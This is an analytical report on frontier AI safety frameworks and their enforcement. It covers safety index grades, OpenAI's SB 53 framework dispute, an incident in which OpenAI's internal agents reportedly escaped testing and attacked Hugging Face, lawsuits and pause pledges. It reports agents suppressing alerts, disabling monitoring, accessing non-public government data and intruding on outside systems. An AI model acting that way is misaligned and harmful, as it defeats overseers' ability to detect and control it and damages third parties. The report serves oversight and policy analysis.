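The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than safety frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators. They used evidence up to 3 June 2026, including model test results, whistleblowing policies and some companies' survey answers. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B- and OpenAI a C+.

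These grades are harder to check than SaferAI's, because each expert chose how to weight the evidence and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. One indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which is better evidence of its leaders' opinions than of how they would handle a dangerous model.

The two assessments agree on the top two companies but not on Meta. SaferAI put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the institute put it well behind. Both could be right, because Meta made more explicit commitments in its framework and the institute also graded what companies do.

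A company may not follow the plan it publishes. xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's abilities and risks, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. A draft of that framework also included specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cybersecurity tests. xAI left the thresholds out of the final version in August 2025, a month after the model came out. Stelling and colleagues don't establish why, but a threshold does very little to constrain a company that can delete it after its model exceeds it.

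A company can also have some capacity without a published plan. The institute gave the Chinese developer Z.ai, which has no published framework, a D- overall but credited it with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure". An official who had read only the published frameworks wouldn't have known about that infrastructure.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so an unclear sentence in a framework can now become a legal problem. The first public dispute came about five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

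*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had put the model in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity, the first time it had done so. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's main policy on catastrophic risk, that rating called for extra safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had violated the California law. OpenAI disputes that it broke the law.

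OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, had read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

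The two readings lead to different results only if a model is high on cybersecurity risk and low on autonomy, as OpenAI rated this one. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

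So even on OpenAI's reading, the company couldn't be sure whether its trigger had been met. A better framework would have a rule for that situation, for instance that the safeguards apply unless tests rule out the ability. OpenAI may have meant the narrower reading all along, but the timing still counts against the company, because a company that clarifies a trigger on release day already knows which reading will let the release go ahead.

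A regulator could find many such ambiguities before they matter by asking the developer to apply its framework to a few hypothetical models. For example, it could have asked two OpenAI employees which safeguards apply to a model that is high on cybersecurity when nobody can tell how autonomous it is. If they had given different answers, the regulator would have found the problem in an afternoon.

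The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There has been no sign of an official decision since, so it is unclear whether California considers this a breach.

The Midas Project has since made further accusations, according to *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, an article in the Romanian business magazine Capital that cites Fortune. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, under which each new model should get a risk level from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These levels determine the safeguards. The Midas Project says OpenAI published no such levels for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

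OpenAI says it complies with the law. It assessed these models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it says is still the foundation of its approach, while the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations. It may also have assigned the levels without publishing them. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control. If so, a company can promise to assess that risk in one document and then assess its models under another that omits it.

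### A week before OpenAI noticed

A response plan can't help until somebody notices that its trigger has been met. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It told the public on 21 July, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

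OpenAI therefore needed about a week after the attack ended to recognise it as its own. If it had also promised to shut down any escaped agent within two hours of finding out, the whole response would have taken about 170 hours, with seven days to notice and two hours to act. Halving the time to notice would save 84 hours, while halving the shutdown time would save one. Plans and drills that start when someone raises the alarm leave out most of this delay.

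OpenAI may have had earlier warnings. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that in the preceding weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the testing environment and were misusing other people's resources. In an earlier letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues cited press reports that someone or something had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several simultaneous evaluations.

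Monitoring is harder for AI developers than for most hazardous industries because an AI system can interfere with it. Alyeska's staff did not face this problem with oil. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A trigger for loss of control is therefore reliable only if it depends on a monitor that the model can't reach.

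The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If OpenAI noticed this in June, it had a serious warning weeks before the July attack on Hugging Face. If it found out only when it went back through its records, its monitoring had missed at least two intrusions into other people's systems.

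OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These self-reported cases are not confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been trivial. The number is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty cases would be a rate of 8% in 1,000 tests but only 0.008% in a million.

The total number of cases matters even if the rate is low. If each loss of control had an independent 1% chance (an invented figure) of turning into an attack on an outside company, the chance of at least one attack in 80 cases would be 1 − 0.99^80, or about 55%. A developer that treated each case as a minor technical fault could easily have missed this cumulative risk.

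### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". In *Path to Astra*, published in September, it described a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and said it had delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. It also promised tighter controls on agents, more isolated testing environments and more spending on ways to intervene quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

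The pauses delayed work that OpenAI wanted to do, but the promised improvements are harder to judge until outsiders test them. More problems emerged in late September, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI's spokesman said the company had notified the affected organisations, but he didn't give the dates an official would need to judge whether the warnings came early enough to be useful.

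Officials reacted mainly by asking for records. On 3 August the fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve eleven kinds of material, including any warnings about testing and any policy or protocol for keeping evaluations safe. They also told it to protect whistleblowers, and to stop evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced cyberattacks until it could prove it could run them responsibly. California opened a formal investigation in September and issued a subpoena around the end of that month. The Federal Trade Commission is examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls the FTC's examination the first official US enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents.

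Under a registry like Mengesha's, the authority would already have had OpenAI's plan for stopping an escaped agent. Instead, the states had to ask for the company's safety procedures after the attack, and getting them has been slow. California's complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the Attorney General and has published detailed technical reports and independent ones.

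The state has brought two claims, under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It is asking for a court order to change how OpenAI works, the profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). A court might count violations quite differently, but if the penalties were that small, the order and the loss of profits would matter far more to a company of OpenAI's size.

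OpenAI argues in its defence that California has singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. This is partly right, since Anthropic's models have also broken into other organisations' systems. A problem shared across labs would be a reason to investigate more companies, and perhaps to require all of them to practise the same response.

Much of what people believe about the response comes from OpenAI or from its opponents in court:

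| Claim | Source | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July | Announcements by both companies | Public |
| OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face | OpenAI's account, which the complaint repeats | Company testimony |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | OpenAI's statement to the Attorney General, as the complaint reports it | Company testimony |
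| OpenAI broke its own internal policies | California's complaint | Allegation; no court has ruled |
| How serious each of the 80 cases was | The state says OpenAI has withheld the details | Unknown to the public |

### A danger that was already on the list

The July attack wasn't mainly a failure to imagine the danger. In SaferAI's assessment, OpenAI scored highest of the twelve companies for finding risks. It tracked several kinds of risk from autonomous models, including models copying themselves and undermining safeguards. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published two months before the attack, included loss of control as one of its four categories.

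According to the complaint, OpenAI had also told the public that it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. California considers these assurances misleading. They were partly performative compliance if the state is right, or false confidence if OpenAI believed them, much like the Coast Guard's faith in Alaska's "perfect system". Internal records may show which it was, and both may be true of different people in the company.

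The Future of Life Institute had identified part of the gap. Using evidence collected before the attack, it advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before doing so widely, and to commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. Neither step would necessarily have prevented the attack, but the first might have led someone to ask how OpenAI would know if an agent got out.

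It's also unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack. There is no sign that the attack injured anyone, so the duty would probably depend on the law's narrow clause about models that deceive their developers. Lawyers could argue for a long time about whether that clause applies, so it is a poor basis for a duty that companies may have to meet within 24 hours.

### Promises to pause

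Developers can also rewrite a plan when following it starts to look burdensome. The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approaches a dangerous threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

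Anthropic made the best-known change. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a third version without that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

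The case for such a condition is that one company's pause may not make anyone safer. If a careful developer stops for six months and three others carry on, one of them still builds the dangerous model, and the careful developer has less influence over what happens next. An open change of policy is also better than a promise that the company secretly expects to break. Mengesha's complaint about cheap talk applies to a pause pledge that nobody believes.

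The institute's reviewers criticized the companies' retreat, which one called a "moving goalpost", and the institute wants Anthropic to restore the commitment. A promise that binds only a company with a big lead is also weak because at most one developer can be well ahead of all the others. If every developer adopted the same condition, none would have to pause in a close race, when the temptation to skip safeguards is greatest.

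Stelling and colleagues raise a similar problem with frameworks that measure risk against what competitors are doing. Suppose each of four companies promises to be no more dangerous than the average of the other three. If one becomes more dangerous, the average for the others rises, and they may become more dangerous too without breaking their promises. Stelling and colleagues also want companies to publish a log of changes with reasons, because outsiders otherwise can't tell a sensible revision from one that weakens the company's commitments. Their 34% for Anthropic applies to the May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced.

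A weaker written promise doesn't always mean weaker conduct. OpenAI, one of the four companies the institute criticised, still paused some of its training in August, after an attack that had embarrassed it around the world. A written trigger would be more useful when a company sees a danger before the public hears about it.

By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the institute, all of them wanted leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on identical terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to go first, and the proposals left open what would start the pause, what would end it and who would decide.

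A registry could help with some of this. If three developers each filed a promise to pause within 48 hours of the other two, an authority could ask all three to start at the same time. But if one would pause only after a theft and another only after a failed biological safety test, a single event might never trigger both pauses. Someone comparing the filings could find this mismatch in advance. The authority would still have no power over a developer in another country that hadn't filed anything.

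### What governments have prepared

The US government has acted quickly against an AI model without having published a plan for doing so. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and within days the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the department used an export-control directive and cited national security, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

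This sort of order suits a model the public already uses, because officials know it exists and can tell whether the company has withdrawn it. It would have been much less useful in July, when the danger came partly from an unreleased model inside OpenAI and the government would first have had to learn that the model had escaped.

China has the clearest written plan, because its national emergency plan names AI security incidents. But the plan doesn't show that Chinese officials could stop a runaway model, and a national plan is no better evidence of that ability than a company's plan.

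Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order in September that calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News. A working switch would be a real capability that an authority could test without warning, but California is still at the research stage. A developer's switch may also fail to stop an agent that has copied itself to another company's computers.

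The heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September that commits them to "robust internal controls". The accord may encourage companies to improve their preparations, but it doesn't specify which official a developer should call in an emergency or what that official would do.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held a tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with companies and other agencies in June 2024. Such an exercise can show, before a real incident, that two agencies each expect the other to take charge. But it doesn't test whether anyone would notice an escaped agent in less than a week, because the organisers begin by announcing that one has escaped.
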